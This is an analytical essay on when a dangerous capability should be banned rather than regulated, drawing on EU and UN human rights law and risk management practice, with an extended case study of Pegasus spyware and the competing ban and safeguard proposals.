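# When a Capability Should Count as Inherently Unsafe Rather Than Mitigable

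## The question and the tests it rests on

A body deciding how to handle a dangerous technology can allow it with safeguards, such as licences, warrants, audits or technical restrictions, that reduce the danger to a level the body accepts. Or it can forbid the technology because no safeguard would reduce the danger enough. Most law on dangerous technology and nearly all industrial safety practice take the first approach. The second has come up for phone spyware, live facial recognition, certain weapons and, more recently, the abilities of advanced AI systems.

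A *capability* is what a tool or an AI system can do, as distinct from what someone uses it for. A danger is *mitigable* if available safeguards can bring it within the limit the decision-maker applies. A capability is *inherently unsafe* if no available safeguard can bring its danger within that limit. A *categorical limit* is a rule that forbids a tool, capability or use without weighing individual cases.

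A police wiretap is intrusive, but a warrant can confine it because the warrant names a line and the equipment picks up the calls on that line. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, a 2015 judgment on telephone interception, the European Court of Human Rights held that an interception order must clearly identify a specific person or a single set of premises, for instance by name, address or telephone number. The court also listed minimum safeguards that national law must set, including which offences can lead to an order, whose telephones the authorities may tap and for how long.

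Spyware such as Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group developed, breaks that match. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) described it as giving the user access to a phone's camera, microphone and location, along with its emails, photos, passwords and applications. A judge can limit the order to calls, but the software still gives access to everything else. Unless somebody has built a narrower version, only the operators' restraint keeps them within the order.

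The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) demands a full ban on spyware in its *Spyware Document Pool*, arguing that the harms "cannot be mitigated or controlled". The *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation* (2024) from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, instead considers how states might regulate spyware in keeping with human rights.

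### The human rights test

Human rights law allows states to interfere with privacy only if they meet a series of conditions. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, sets out these conditions for AI.

The interference must first have a basis in law, and the law must specify in detail when officials may interfere. A secret practice fails this test, however useful it is. Second, the interference must serve a legitimate aim. Surveillance tools seldom fail this test, at least on paper, because fighting terrorism and serious crime plainly qualifies.

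The next test, necessity, requires that the measure work and that no less intrusive measure would work as well. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes this in its *Preliminary Remarks on Modern Spyware* (2022) as a combined, fact-based assessment of effectiveness and intrusiveness. A government that wants a powerful tool therefore has to show both that the tool produces results and that ordinary methods would not have produced them.

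The last condition is proportionality, which means that the harm a measure does to rights must not outweigh what it achieves. Lawyers also use the word for the whole sequence of conditions. A more serious interference needs a stronger reason. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a police request for the names and addresses of people whose SIM cards had been active in a stolen phone. The Court found the interference minor, so fighting ordinary crime was enough to justify it. If the data had allowed precise conclusions about people's private lives, only fighting serious crime would have justified handing it over.

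Safeguards matter most in the last two steps. A time limit or an independent check reduces the harm, which is why the usual result of the test is permission with conditions. But the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights points out that the same steps "can also lead to the conclusion that certain measures must not be taken". One example is a requirement that telecommunications companies retain everyone's communications data indiscriminately. Another is compulsory biometric identification for people who receive welfare benefits, which the High Commissioner considers disproportionate if the state provides no alternative. The state can resolve the objection to biometric identification by offering another way to identify oneself. The objection to indiscriminate retention is to the design of the measure, so the state has to replace it with a narrower one.

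The High Commissioner adds that states must look at the cumulative effect of their measures. Before deploying a new AI surveillance tool, a state must assess its existing surveillance capacities. So the same tool could pass the test in one country and fail it in another.

### The essence of a right

EU law also has a different kind of rule. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) requires any limitation on a right to have a basis in law and "respect the essence" of that right. The essence is the core of the right, which no aim can justify taking away. Necessity and proportionality are separate requirements, set out in the article's next sentence.

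In *Limits on Limitations* (2019), written in a personal capacity, Koen Lenaerts, the President of the Court of Justice, says that a court should first ask whether the measure leaves the essence intact. If it does not, the measure is unlawful and the court does no weighing. If it does, the court then tests proportionality, and the measure can still fail.

Two of the Court's cases show the two routes. *Schrems* (2015) concerned a European Commission decision that let companies transfer personal data to the United States, where public authorities had generalised access to the content of communications. The Court held that this compromised the essence of the right to private life. It struck the decision down without balancing privacy against security, so no evidence of security gains could have saved it. *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned a directive that obliged companies to store metadata,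 the records of who contacted whom and when, for practically everyone. Because the directive did not cover the content of communications, the Court found the essence of the right intact and went on to weigh privacy against security. It accepted that the data was useful against serious crime, but declared the directive invalid because it lacked clear and precise rules limiting the interference to what was strictly necessary, a defect that better rules might have fixed.

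Lenaerts draws two criteria from the case law for deciding whether a measure reaches the essence of a right, namely how intense the limitation is and how far it extends. A measure does not reach the essence if it leaves other aspects of the right alone, or if it applies only in specific circumstances because of what a person has done. For example, a French rule that barred people convicted of serious crimes from voting in European elections left the essence of the right to vote intact. Targeted surveillance is hard to classify by these criteria because a tool that strips one suspect of all privacy interferes as intensely as possible, yet it may apply to very few people and only because of their conduct.

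Scarcello (2020), in *Preserving the ‘Essence’ of Fundamental Rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter*, doubts that courts can find the core of a right without weighing it against other interests, because those who believe in a fixed core have never given a satisfactory method for locating it. Saying that the essence is gone when the right ceases to exist for its holder does not help, because in a minimal sense that happens whenever a court lets another interest prevail. For example, a journalist who may not publish a particular story has lost press freedom for that story. Scarcello considers a violation of the essence to be simply an extreme case of disproportion, and the European Court of Human Rights has at times treated it that way.

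The objection is a good one, and the criteria of intensity and extent do look like matters of degree. Still, Scarcello acknowledges that the idea of a fixed core prevails among scholars and has the support of several constitutional courts, and the Court of Justice generally follows the order that Lenaerts describes. If the essence is fixed, no benefit can reopen a finding against a tool, whereas a large enough benefit could in principle do so if the essence is the far end of a scale. On either view, the finding can change when the tool changes, since a version that intrudes much less on its target is a different interference.

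### The risk management cycle

Engineers and safety regulators approach dangerous technology differently. Their standard method is a cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, with monitoring throughout, as set out in ISO's general international guideline, *Risk management* (2018). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines each stage of the cycle for advanced AI.

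An organisation first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, including through misuse, and assesses how likely and how severe each harm would be. If the risk exceeds the criteria, the organisation reduces it. Safety engineers prefer to change the design of the product itself, then to add guards and protective devices, and only then to rely on warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. The organisation then compares the remaining risk, called the *residual risk*, with the criteria and decides whether to accept it. Ziosi and colleagues describe three options for an AI developer that rejects the residual risk: add further mitigations, halt deployment, or recall a model already on the market.

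AI companies have adopted versions of this cycle in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules on what dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each one triggers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework. The EU's AI Act also makes the cycle a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 9*, the provider of such a system must take measures until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, so it excludes dangers that nobody can reduce in those ways. The Act has a separate chapter on prohibited practices.

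The cycle can therefore end in a refusal, but it differs from the human rights test in who sets the limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, within the law, and expects that level to change over time (*Framing Risk*, 2023). Other industries are stricter. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the federal regulator rather than individual companies sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Under the human rights test, a state cannot decide what level of privacy violations to tolerate in the way a company chooses a risk threshold, although courts may leave it some room in applying the test.

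The two methods also treat trade-offs differently. Under an established principle of risk management, an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. The essence rule does not allow a gain in security to offset the loss of a right's core. A method that adds up scores can also easily miss harms to human rights, which Ziosi and colleagues observe are difficult to express as risk estimates, even rough qualitative ones. They also observe that developers have no settled way to decide whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

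### What a limit covers and how long it lasts

A ban still has to specify what it forbids. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights calls for prohibiting certain AI "technologies, applications or use cases", and the choice among these has large consequences.

A limit on a use forbids a purpose or practice but not the tool itself. The High Commissioner's proposed ban on social scoring by governments is an example, because the data analysis behind such scoring would remain lawful for other purposes. A limit on a system forbids one particular product or installation, as when a Dutch court banned a welfare fraud detection system that combined data on people's jobs, housing, benefits and health insurance. A limit on a capability applies to any tool that has that capability, whoever makes it. The EDPS proposed such a limit when it called for a ban on developing and deploying spyware "with the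 capability of Pegasus".

Use limits leave every legitimate use available, but they depend on users obeying them and on someone noticing when users don't. Capability limits depend less on users' compliance, but they also remove some legitimate uses. This loss is greatest for a *general-purpose model*, an AI model that uses the same underlying abilities for many tasks, both harmless and harmful.

Limits also differ in how they end. A ban has no built-in end, while a *moratorium* lasts only until stated conditions are met. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommends bans on AI applications that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law, and moratoriums on high-risk systems "unless and until adequate safeguards" are in place. The conditions for lifting the recommended moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as live facial recognition, include proof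 from the authorities that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the technology. NIST similarly says that development and deployment of AI systems with unacceptable risks should cease "until risks can be sufficiently managed".

Whether a capability is inherently unsafe depends on the safeguards available at the time, even though the word "inherently" misleadingly suggests a permanent property of the technology. The EDPS allowed for this even with Pegasus, noting reports that operators might be able to switch some features off, which could affect the assessment of necessity and proportionality. A mitigable capability can also become inherently unsafe if its safeguards stop working and nothing replaces them. Bans are therefore open to revision in principle, as moratoriums are, but only a moratorium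 states in advance what would end it. A ban lasts until a lawmaker or court decides to reconsider it.

### Who decides, and with what force

The legal force of similar wording depends on who wrote it. The Court of Justice annuls or declares invalid any EU measure that fails to respect the essence of a right, and a national measure that implements EU law must be set aside for the same failure. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the state that is party to the case, and other states use them as a guide to how the court would rule on them. Legislation such as the AI Act binds everyone within its scope.

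Most of the other bodies in this field mainly advise. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommends that states ban or suspend technologies but cannot force them to. UN special rapporteurs cannot force states to act either. They are independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to examine a subject such as freedom of expression or extreme poverty, and they publish reports and write to governments about particular cases. The Venice Commission's *Mandate and Founding Documents* describe it as the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional matters, and its opinions contain recommendations. Such advice can still shape law, because courts cite it and legislators borrow from it.

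The European Data Protection Supervisor has enforcement powers over the EU's own institutions but not over the member states' police and intelligence services, the likely buyers of spyware in Europe. It presented its call for a ban as a contribution to a discussion.

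## Pegasus: why the EU's data protection supervisor called for a ban

In 2015 the EDPS asked for regulation of intrusive surveillance tools. In February 2022, seven months after an international group of journalists revealed how governments were using Pegasus, it called for a ban. It had concluded that the technical features of such spyware make its use very hard to control, and that Europe had to rethink its safeguards.

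### How Pegasus works

Pegasus can attack almost any iPhone or Android phone, and the target's mobile number can be enough to start. Many hacking tools need the victim to tap a link or open an attachment, but Pegasus can use a *zero-click* attack, which requires nothing from the victim, so being careful doesn't protect them. The attack exploits an unfixed flaw in the phone's software. The EDPS doubts that even Apple and Google can protect users fully, because companies like NSO may be able to pay highly skilled engineers just to look for such flaws.

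Once on a phone, Pegasus obtains root privileges, the highest level of control over a device. Amnesty International's Security Lab, which the EDPS quotes, concluded that Pegasus "can do more than what the owner of the device can do". It can read encrypted messages because the phone decrypts them for its owner. The operator can also send messages from the phone. The EDPS adds that an operator might gain access to the owner's digital credentials or identity apps and impersonate the owner.

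Pegasus infections are hard to prove afterwards. Security researchers suspect that recent versions stay in the phone's temporary memory and vanish when it powers down. Researchers could prove infections on iPhones because those phones kept adequate logs. Android phones didn't, so the confirmed cases probably leave out many Android users. Vendors can also run the attack from their own cloud servers and give customers access through a website. An inspector visiting the customer's offices would then have no copy of the software to examine.

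A 2022 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (A/HRC/51/17) gives figures for the scale of the targeting. Reporters used a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers and forensic tests on infected phones to identify targets, including at least 189 journalists, 85 human rights defenders and over 600 politicians and government officials. NSO told a European Parliament committee in June 2022 that its customers target 12,000 to 13,000 people a year. It has reported 60 government agencies in 45 countries as customers.

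A rate of abuse cannot be calculated from these numbers. The first set of figures is a minimum, and it does not count infected phones because the leaked list mixed potential targets with actual ones. NSO's figure covers every target of every customer in one year but does not show who they were. The share of Pegasus operations that pursued terrorists and serious criminals could be large or small. The figures do show that the targeting of journalists and politicians went well beyond a few isolated cases.

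### The argument from necessity to essence

The EDPS considers whether authorities in the EU could lawfully use Pegasus against terrorism and serious crime. It accepts that fighting them is a legitimate aim. It also accepts, based on Court of Justice case law, that a serious and genuine threat to national security can justify very serious interferences with rights under strict conditions.

The EDPS then turns to necessity. NSO says that its technologies have helped to prevent terrorist attacks, break up paedophile and drug-trafficking rings and find kidnapped children. If that is true, the tool works, but necessity also requires that less intrusive methods would not have done as well. The EDPS found this difficult to judge because so little verifiable information about Pegasus is public, so it leaves necessity open and rests its case on proportionality. It could have held the lack of information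 against the governments, since a state that interferes with a right has to justify doing so, and governments are partly responsible for the secrecy.

A smartphone holds its owner's messages and photos and records where its owner goes. The EDPS first concludes that a tool with unlimited access to all this is "highly unlikely" to be proportionate. It then argues that the interference is so severe that the individual "is in fact deprived" of privacy. Because this affects the essence of the right, the EDPS concludes that using the tool cannot be proportionate, even if it is necessary for a legitimate aim.

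The EDPS treats the loss of the essence as the reason the measure is disproportionate. This differs slightly from the order Lenaerts describes, in which a court that finds the essence violated stops before considering proportionality. It is closer to Scarcello's view that such a violation is an extreme case of disproportion. But on Scarcello's view a large enough benefit could in principle prevail, and the EDPS rules that out.

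*Schrems*, the precedent the EDPS cites, is also an imperfect fit, because it concerned public authorities with generalised access to the content of communications, whereas Pegasus operators choose their targets one at a time. The paper's finding about the target addresses only intensity, not extent, which is the other of Lenaerts's two criteria. A defender of targeted hacking could say that a suspect under a short, judge-approved order loses privacy for a few weeks because of his own conduct, much as a prisoner loses liberty.

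A good reply, which the EDPS does not make, is that a time limit restrains a wiretap but does little to limit how much of a person's life the state sees through their phone. With a wiretap, the police hear only the calls made while the order lasts. A phone contains years of old messages, photos and notes, and an operator with full access can copy them on the first day. The essence argument is therefore plausible for the full-featured tool, but *Schrems* does not settle it.

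### Harm beyond the target's privacy

The paper also gives grounds for a ban that would count in an ordinary weighing of benefits and harms, even if a court rejected the essence argument.

Some of the harm falls on people other than the target. An operator who turns on the microphone records whoever is nearby, such as people sitting close to the target in a restaurant, an example the EDPS gives. The operator also sees what other people have written to the target. A wiretap likewise captures the innocent person at the other end of the line, but not strangers in the same room. A warrant cannot name those strangers, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Switching off the microphone and camera would protect them, but not the people who write to the target.

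Pegasus also removes the confidentiality between a suspect and a lawyer. Police who tap a line can stop listening when the lawyer calls. A phone may also hold confidential material in draft notes or photographed documents, which an operator may have to open to find out what they are. If the case comes to trial, the prosecuting state may already have seen the defence's preparation.

Courts may also be unable to trust evidence from a hacked phone, because someone with full control of a device can write to it as well as read from it. The EDPS said that a next generation of spyware might plant evidence. Six months later, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote that an intruder can already alter, delete or add files, and so forge evidence to incriminate or blackmail someone. A defendant would struggle to show that a file was planted, because the software leaves few traces and many forensic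 experts may lack the knowledge to examine it. The EDPS concludes that evidence gathered this way could encroach on the right to a fair trial. This objection applies to criminal proceedings and has much less force if the authorities want only to find a bomb before it goes off.

The last ground is the risk to everyone who owns a phone. An attack like Pegasus works only while the flaw it exploits remains unfixed, so the vendor and its customers have a reason not to report the flaw to the phone's manufacturer. The same flaw exists on other people's phones, where criminals or foreign intelligence services may find it. The EDPS warns that every phone user is exposed to large-scale security breaches for as long as the law permits such tools, however strict the conditions. It compares this danger to that of encryption backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that let someone bypass encryption. It also points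 to *Digital Rights Ireland*, where the risk of unlawful access to the stored data was among the Court's reasons for striking down the directive.

A judge who approves a single operation can do little about this last harm. The judge can decide whose phone the police may enter and for how long, but the flaw remains on all the other phones.

### The exception and the ban

The EDPS found that the use of Pegasus cannot be proportionate. But given reports that operators might be able to switch certain features off, it could not rule out that using some features would pass both tests in a situation of very serious threat, such as an imminent terrorist attack. It said such cases would be exceptional and could not justify wider or systematic use. It concluded that "regular deployment" of Pegasus or similar spyware would be incompatible with EU law.

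Later in the document, the EDPS says that a ban on development and deployment would be "the most effective option" for protecting rights and freedoms. This is a policy judgment, and it goes further than the legal conclusion, which covers only regular use. The same paragraph then proposes safeguards in case authorities use such tools in exceptional situations anyway. Among other things, judges should review the surveillance before and after it happens, and should know what kind of surveillance they are approving.

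The ban and the exception may be compatible if they concern different tools. The proposed ban covers spyware "with the capability of Pegasus", so a version built without the most intrusive functions would arguably fall outside it. If an operator can turn those functions back on, however, the tool still has the capability of Pegasus, and the ban would forbid its use even against an imminent attack. The EDPS wrote of features that might be "switched off", and it listed safeguards on the assumption that authorities might use the banned tools themselves. The ban would therefore probably rule out some uses that the EDPS concedes might be lawful.

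Lawmakers often forbid harmless cases along with harmful ones. A speed limit applies to skilled drivers on empty roads because the police cannot sort safe speeding from dangerous speeding. A ban on Pegasus can be justified in the same way, but only if authorities who hold the tool for exceptional cases will also use it in others and oversight will not stop them. The legal analysis does not establish this. The justification also depends on judging that such abuse would do more harm than giving up the tool in the rare cases where its use would be lawful.

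Much of the paper supports this premise, though the EDPS never states it as a step in its argument. Customers vetted by NSO used Pegasus against journalists, lawyers and opposition leaders. Governments can invoke national security to legitimise politically motivated surveillance, and weak courts and a weak press make abuse easier. In many cases, civil society groups discovered the abuse.

The flaws that Pegasus depends on give a second reason to ban its development. An agency that wants to be ready for one emergency in ten years needs a working attack for all ten, so using the tool rarely does little to reduce the risk that unfixed flaws pose to other phone users. That risk exists even if the agency never abuses the tool. However, this argument applies to every tool that breaks in through unfixed flaws, including one that copies only a single conversation, so it would support a wider ban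 than the one the EDPS proposed.

An EU ban on development would also affect European vendors more than NSO, an Israeli company, on which it would have limited effect. In its inquiry report on Pegasus and similar spyware, the European Parliament (2023) described the industry as firmly established in the EU and said that spyware was going from EU countries to undemocratic regimes in blatant violation of export rules.

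### Bodies that stopped short of a ban

In August 2022, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights accepted most of the same facts but reached a more cautious conclusion. The High Commissioner wrote in paragraph 19 of the report that there are "strong arguments" that tools such as Pegasus "could affect the essence" of the right to privacy, whereas the EDPS had said that they do affect it. The High Commissioner cites the EDPS paper for this point, so the UN report adds some authority to the essence argument but little new reasoning.

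Drafts and search histories on a phone can reveal what a person is thinking before they have told anyone. In paragraph 19, the High Commissioner says there are strong arguments that tools such as Pegasus also interfere with the freedoms of thought and opinion. These are absolute rights, so a state may not weigh them against security. A court that accepted this argument would reach the same result as under the essence rule without having to decide what belongs to the core of privacy.

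Even so, paragraph 19 allows states to use spyware, but only to prevent or investigate a specific serious crime or a grave threat to national security, and only against people suspected of involvement. Less intrusive measures must have failed or be clearly futile. A judicial body must approve the operation beforehand, and the operators may collect only relevant data. The High Commissioner wants a moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of hacking tools until a safeguards regime based on human rights is in place. The report says that many countries lack clear public laws on hacking, but that some have frameworks that would comply with international human rights law. On this view, safeguards can mitigate the danger, though most governments do not yet have adequate ones.

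The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. The same UN report describes Pegasus as giving "complete and unrestricted access" to a phone. An operator with such access can hardly avoid seeing irrelevant data, so the condition about relevant data may exclude Pegasus in its full form. The moratorium also covers hacking tools in general, while the EDPS's proposed ban covers only those as powerful as Pegasus.

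Two parliamentary bodies also preferred conditions to a ban. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe would allow Pegasus-type spyware as a last resort in exceptional situations, and it asked states to consider versions without some of the most invasive features. In June 2023, after its inquiry, the European Parliament proposed EU standards for the use of spyware. According to the briefing *Setting spyware standards after the Pegasus scandal*, these include prior judicial approval, independent oversight after the surveillance and a duty to notify the people concerned.

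The campaign group Privacy International took a stricter view in its *Statement before the European Parliament hearing on "Spyware and ePrivacy"* (2022), telling the inquiry that authorities using spyware might never be able to demonstrate that they comply with human rights law. Even a careful agency may be unable to prove to a court what its software did inside a phone, and this objection is hard to answer because Pegasus leaves only faint traces.

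### Whether safeguards have contained the abuse

The bodies that favour conditions rely heavily on approval by a judge, which an inquiry in Israel showed to be only a partial safeguard. The inquiry followed a business newspaper's report that the Israeli police had used Pegasus to spy on public figures. Government investigators found that the police had used the technology only after obtaining a warrant, but that the large volume of information they received exceeded their legal authority (Associated Press, 2022). Lawfare's *Stay Calm and Proceed With Caution* adds that the police mainly used a version of Pegasus called Saifan, and that the inquiry rejected key parts of the newspaper's story. The warrants seem to have limited whose phones the police entered, but they did not limit what the software collected.

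In Italy, the doubt is about the choice of targets. Access Now's *Armenia spyware victims* reports that an Italian committee confirmed the country's intelligence services had used Graphite, spyware made by Paragon Solutions, against two men involved in rescuing migrants at sea, one of them the founder of a rescue organisation. The committee asserted that the surveillance was legally authorised but did not explain how the men's work threatened national security.

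Hungary is the most direct counterexample to the EDPS, because its data protection authority, NAIH, examined the actual use of Pegasus there and found no violation. NAIH spent six months investigating the security services and the justice ministry's practice of licensing surveillance, and its president, Attila Péterfalvi, announced the result in January 2022. NAIH did plan to file a criminal complaint over the leaked list of phone numbers and the personal data of 300 people, according to Daily News Hungary's *Spyware scandal*. The English version of NAIH's findings, *Findings of the investigation of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), is dated 16 February, one day after the EDPS paper.

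NAIH's 55-page report concluded that the services had fully complied with Hungarian law, according to Hungary Today. The EDPS instead asked whether using such a tool could be compatible with EU fundamental rights at all. Both could be right if Hungarian law permits surveillance that EU law forbids. NAIH's finding would count against the premise about abuse only if outsiders could see why the surveillance of each person was justified, and much of that reasoning is classified.

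Hungarian prosecutors closed their own investigation in June 2022 for "absence of a crime". XpatLoop's *Probe Into Pegasus Spyware Dropped in Hungary* (2022) reports that they said people under secret surveillance were not necessarily criminal suspects. In such cases, the prosecutors had looked for harm to those people and found none. But the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights would allow spyware only against suspects, so a practice that passed every check in Hungary could fail one of the basic conditions in paragraph 19.

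On 4 December 2026, Péter Magyar, who has replaced Viktor Orbán as Hungary's prime minister, said an internal review had found that the country's secret services had been used for political purposes under Orbán. He said the main intelligence agency had watched government critics and the opposition without justification and had illegally gathered information on businesspeople and public figures, according to Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice*. The review identified 40 cases that may have legal consequences, and journalists may be among the people watched, according to ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026). The agency has sent parliament an interim report, according to B.T.'s *Magyar* (2026).

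These are allegations by Magyar, a political rival of Orbán whose own party was among the alleged targets. The news accounts do not mention Pegasus, so they do not show that NAIH was wrong about it, but they make its finding less reassuring. One case in the review came to light after the authorities questioned two IT specialists linked to Magyar's party in July 2025, more than three years after NAIH cleared the services. Veridica reports that police found signs of an operation to break into the party's computer systems.

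In these cases, official approval failed to limit what spyware collected, and official reviews cleared its use without explaining why the targets were chosen. The argument for a ban needs the stronger premise that every oversight system must fail, which the cases do not establish, and the Israeli warrants appear to have been partly effective. A ban has a practical advantage where reviews are secret. An overseer who enforces conditions has to judge whether each target was a genuine threat, often from classified files. Under a ban, buying or holding the tool is already a breach, which a contract or a payment can prove.

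The EU may have difficulty imposing such a ban on the agencies that matter most. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and the users in Hungary and Italy were intelligence services. The European Parliament limited its proposed standards to law enforcement because of limits on the EU's legal powers. The EDPS argues that governments cannot use national security as an argument against EU involvement, and that the European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions bind intelligence services even where EU law does not apply. A ban on development would at least apply to companies, which the EU can regulate more easily than intelligence services.

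## Whether spyware could be redesigned to be lawful

The EDPS conceded that Pegasus with some features switched off might be lawful in an extreme emergency, which raises the question of whether anyone could build spyware that human rights law would allow more generally. In April 2023 a UN expert listed the minimum features such a tool would need. Amnesty International would ban only spyware that nobody can restrict or inspect, while EDRi would ban all spyware because it thinks no safeguard is enough. Courts and governments in several European countries treat spyware as something the law can regulate.

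### The minimum features

In *Global Regulation of the Counter-Terrorism Spyware Technology Trade* (2023), Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, lists requirements for spyware. She says it must let users target specific data instead of recording everything automatically. It must leave data about the target's contacts alone unless the investigation specifically requires it. It must have built-in ways to prevent harmful use, such as a system that flags apparent misuse and a "kill switch" that stops it. It must also keep a permanent, uneditable record of what each user did and when, including any changes to data.

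The record must also contain an identifier that lets a court determine which company made the software and which customer originally received it. The court could then order disclosure of the rest of the record. At present, victims often can't find out whom to sue. In *The Negation of Human Rights Under the Pretext of “Security”*, Milica Tošić (2026) describes at least two verified attempts to infect a Serbian journalist's phone with Pegasus in early 2025. Nobody has formally identified the agency responsible.

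Ní Aoláin writes that spyware without these features "cannot, however otherwise tightly regulated, be capable of human rights compliance", so a strict warrant system cannot make up for their absence. But she doesn't say that having them is enough to make spyware lawful. She also wants an international agreement on the use and trade of spyware, and she leaves open whether states will eventually need a total ban. David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, has suggested that they may, citing the treaty against land mines as a precedent.

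The requirement to target specific data is weaker than it looks. Phones keep apps separate, so software that reads another app's messages has to break that separation, and the privileges this takes will usually let it read much more. A narrow tool is then a program with broad access and instructions to use only part of it, and anyone who can change the instructions can make it read more. Ní Aoláin's wording also lets the operator choose the data, and the operator could choose everything. The record would show this afterwards, but preventing it would require someone else to control what the software can do.

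A kill switch has a similar problem, because somebody has to control it. A vendor that can see its customers' targets could stop an abusive operation, but it would lose money by cutting customers off, and intelligence services may refuse to let a foreign company watch their work. It would be better for an independent authority to control the switch, if governments agreed to give it that power.

### Amnesty's narrower ban

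Two of these features, selective collection and the permanent record, correspond to the two tests Amnesty would use to decide whether to ban a tool. A tool is *limitable* if someone can restrict its functions to what one lawful purpose needs. It is *auditable* if its use leaves a record that an independent body can check. Amnesty calls spyware that fails either test *highly invasive spyware*, and puts Pegasus and Predator, which the vendor Intellexa sells, in this category.

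Amnesty International's *Written Third Party Submissions* (2025), filed with the European Court of Human Rights, explains why each failing makes the spyware unlawful. European case law requires states to collect no more data than is strictly necessary for a legitimate aim. If a tool gives access to the whole phone by default and nobody can limit that access, a judge's order cannot make the collection comply. In support, Amnesty cites the European Data Protection Supervisor's finding that such spyware deprives its target of the essence of privacy.

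The auditing argument works even if the essence argument fails. Like Privacy International, Amnesty objects that nobody can verify whether the operators followed the warrant or any other safeguard. It adds that targets lose their right to an effective remedy, since they often cannot prove they were surveilled.

Amnesty is less convincing when it argues that nobody can independently audit Pegasus because makers build spyware to evade detection. Software can hide from its target and still leave a record for an inspector. A wiretap is also secret, but a court can check it against the phone company's records. Amnesty accepts that a spyware provider might be able to oversee what its customers do, so a record held outside the phone seems possible. The objection therefore applies to existing spyware, but a different design might avoid it.

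Such a record would be only as reliable as the software that writes it. A hidden function could copy files without making an entry, so an inspector would also need to examine the code and the operator's servers. Vendors whose business depends on secret ways into phones are unlikely to welcome such inspections.

For spyware that is both limitable and auditable, Amnesty wants a moratorium on use, sale and transfer until states have safeguards that can prevent abuse in practice. It emphasises four:

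- A warrant from an independent judge, with a time limit. The judge must find reasonable suspicion against the individual in a case of the most serious kind, and must establish that less restrictive means would not work.
- Independent oversight of each use and of the system as a whole.
- Notice to everyone who was under surveillance, as soon as it would not jeopardise the investigation, with the reasons and the material collected.
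- Public information about the rules and the agencies involved, including how many requests to use spyware the authorities approved and refused.

In Amnesty's view, a government that meets all four requirements still cannot lawfully use Pegasus, because no legal safeguard can make up for the flaws in its design.

### EDRi's case for banning all spyware

EDRi's *Spyware and state abuse*, published in June 2025, defines spyware by what the software does, regardless of who makes or uses it. To qualify, software must run on a device without the user's free and informed consent and must compromise the device's integrity, which means modifying some part of it, even if only its temporary memory. It must get in mainly by exploiting vulnerabilities, which for EDRi include deceiving the user, implanting something physically or arranging access before the device is sold. Once installed, it must work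 automatically or take commands remotely. It may target individuals or groups, or spread indiscriminately.

Software that meets these conditions is spyware if it can watch activity on the device as it happens, gather stored data, send data to someone else, control the device, or alter or fabricate information. The definition excludes remote support programs that ask the user's permission and forensic tools that copy data without altering the device.

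EDRi rejects narrower definitions for two reasons. A ban on only the most invasive tools would leave many others outside the law, and the industry tends to develop products that fit such gaps. Definitions that depend on the maker's purpose are also easy to avoid. EU export guidance, for example, covers items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so a company could market identical software for another purpose.

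The first reason is a serious objection to Amnesty's approach. A vendor could add a settings menu and a log to an existing product and claim that it is now limitable and auditable. Regulators would then have to test whether the restrictions hold, whereas under EDRi's definition they would mostly need to establish how the software gets into a phone. EDRi cites a 2023 US executive order as a precedent for defining spyware broadly. But the order targets commercial spyware that has been misused or risks being misused, so a government can define spyware broadly without banning all of it.

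The definition doesn't explain why a narrow tool would be unlawful. EDRi argues that point by comparing spyware with older methods. Police choose where to place a hidden microphone, a GPS tracker reveals only location, and a house search covers only what officers find there at the time. Spyware can do all of this at once, wherever the target goes. Tošić similarly argues that spyware is "inherently indiscriminate" and so cannot satisfy Serbian rules that require surveillance to be selective. These are good arguments against Pegasus, but they are much weaker against software that reads one app and cannot turn on the microphone.

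Like the EDPS, EDRi argues that courts cannot trust evidence from a hacked phone and that unfixed flaws leave every user less secure. A reliable log might answer much of the objection about evidence. The objection about unfixed flaws would apply even to a redesigned tool, and it is the best reason for a total ban.

Whether it is good enough depends on how much police would lose. EDRi answers that states have never been able to read everything, and that in a free society some communications must stay out of their reach. That is true, but human rights law allows serious interference when it is necessary, so a government with good evidence that spyware solves grave crimes would still have a case. Such evidence is scarce. The Venice Commission compiled information on whether states had officially evaluated the need for spyware, and most of the states covered had no evaluation to report.

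### Regulation through law

The Venice Commission's December 2024 report is about regulating spyware, but the Commission shares some of EDRi's concerns. According to Tošić, who quotes the report but calls for a complete ban, the Commission warns that spyware can gather "surplus information", meaning data irrelevant to the investigation, including data about people around the target. The Commission says this "raises serious questions about the proportionality of any use of spyware".

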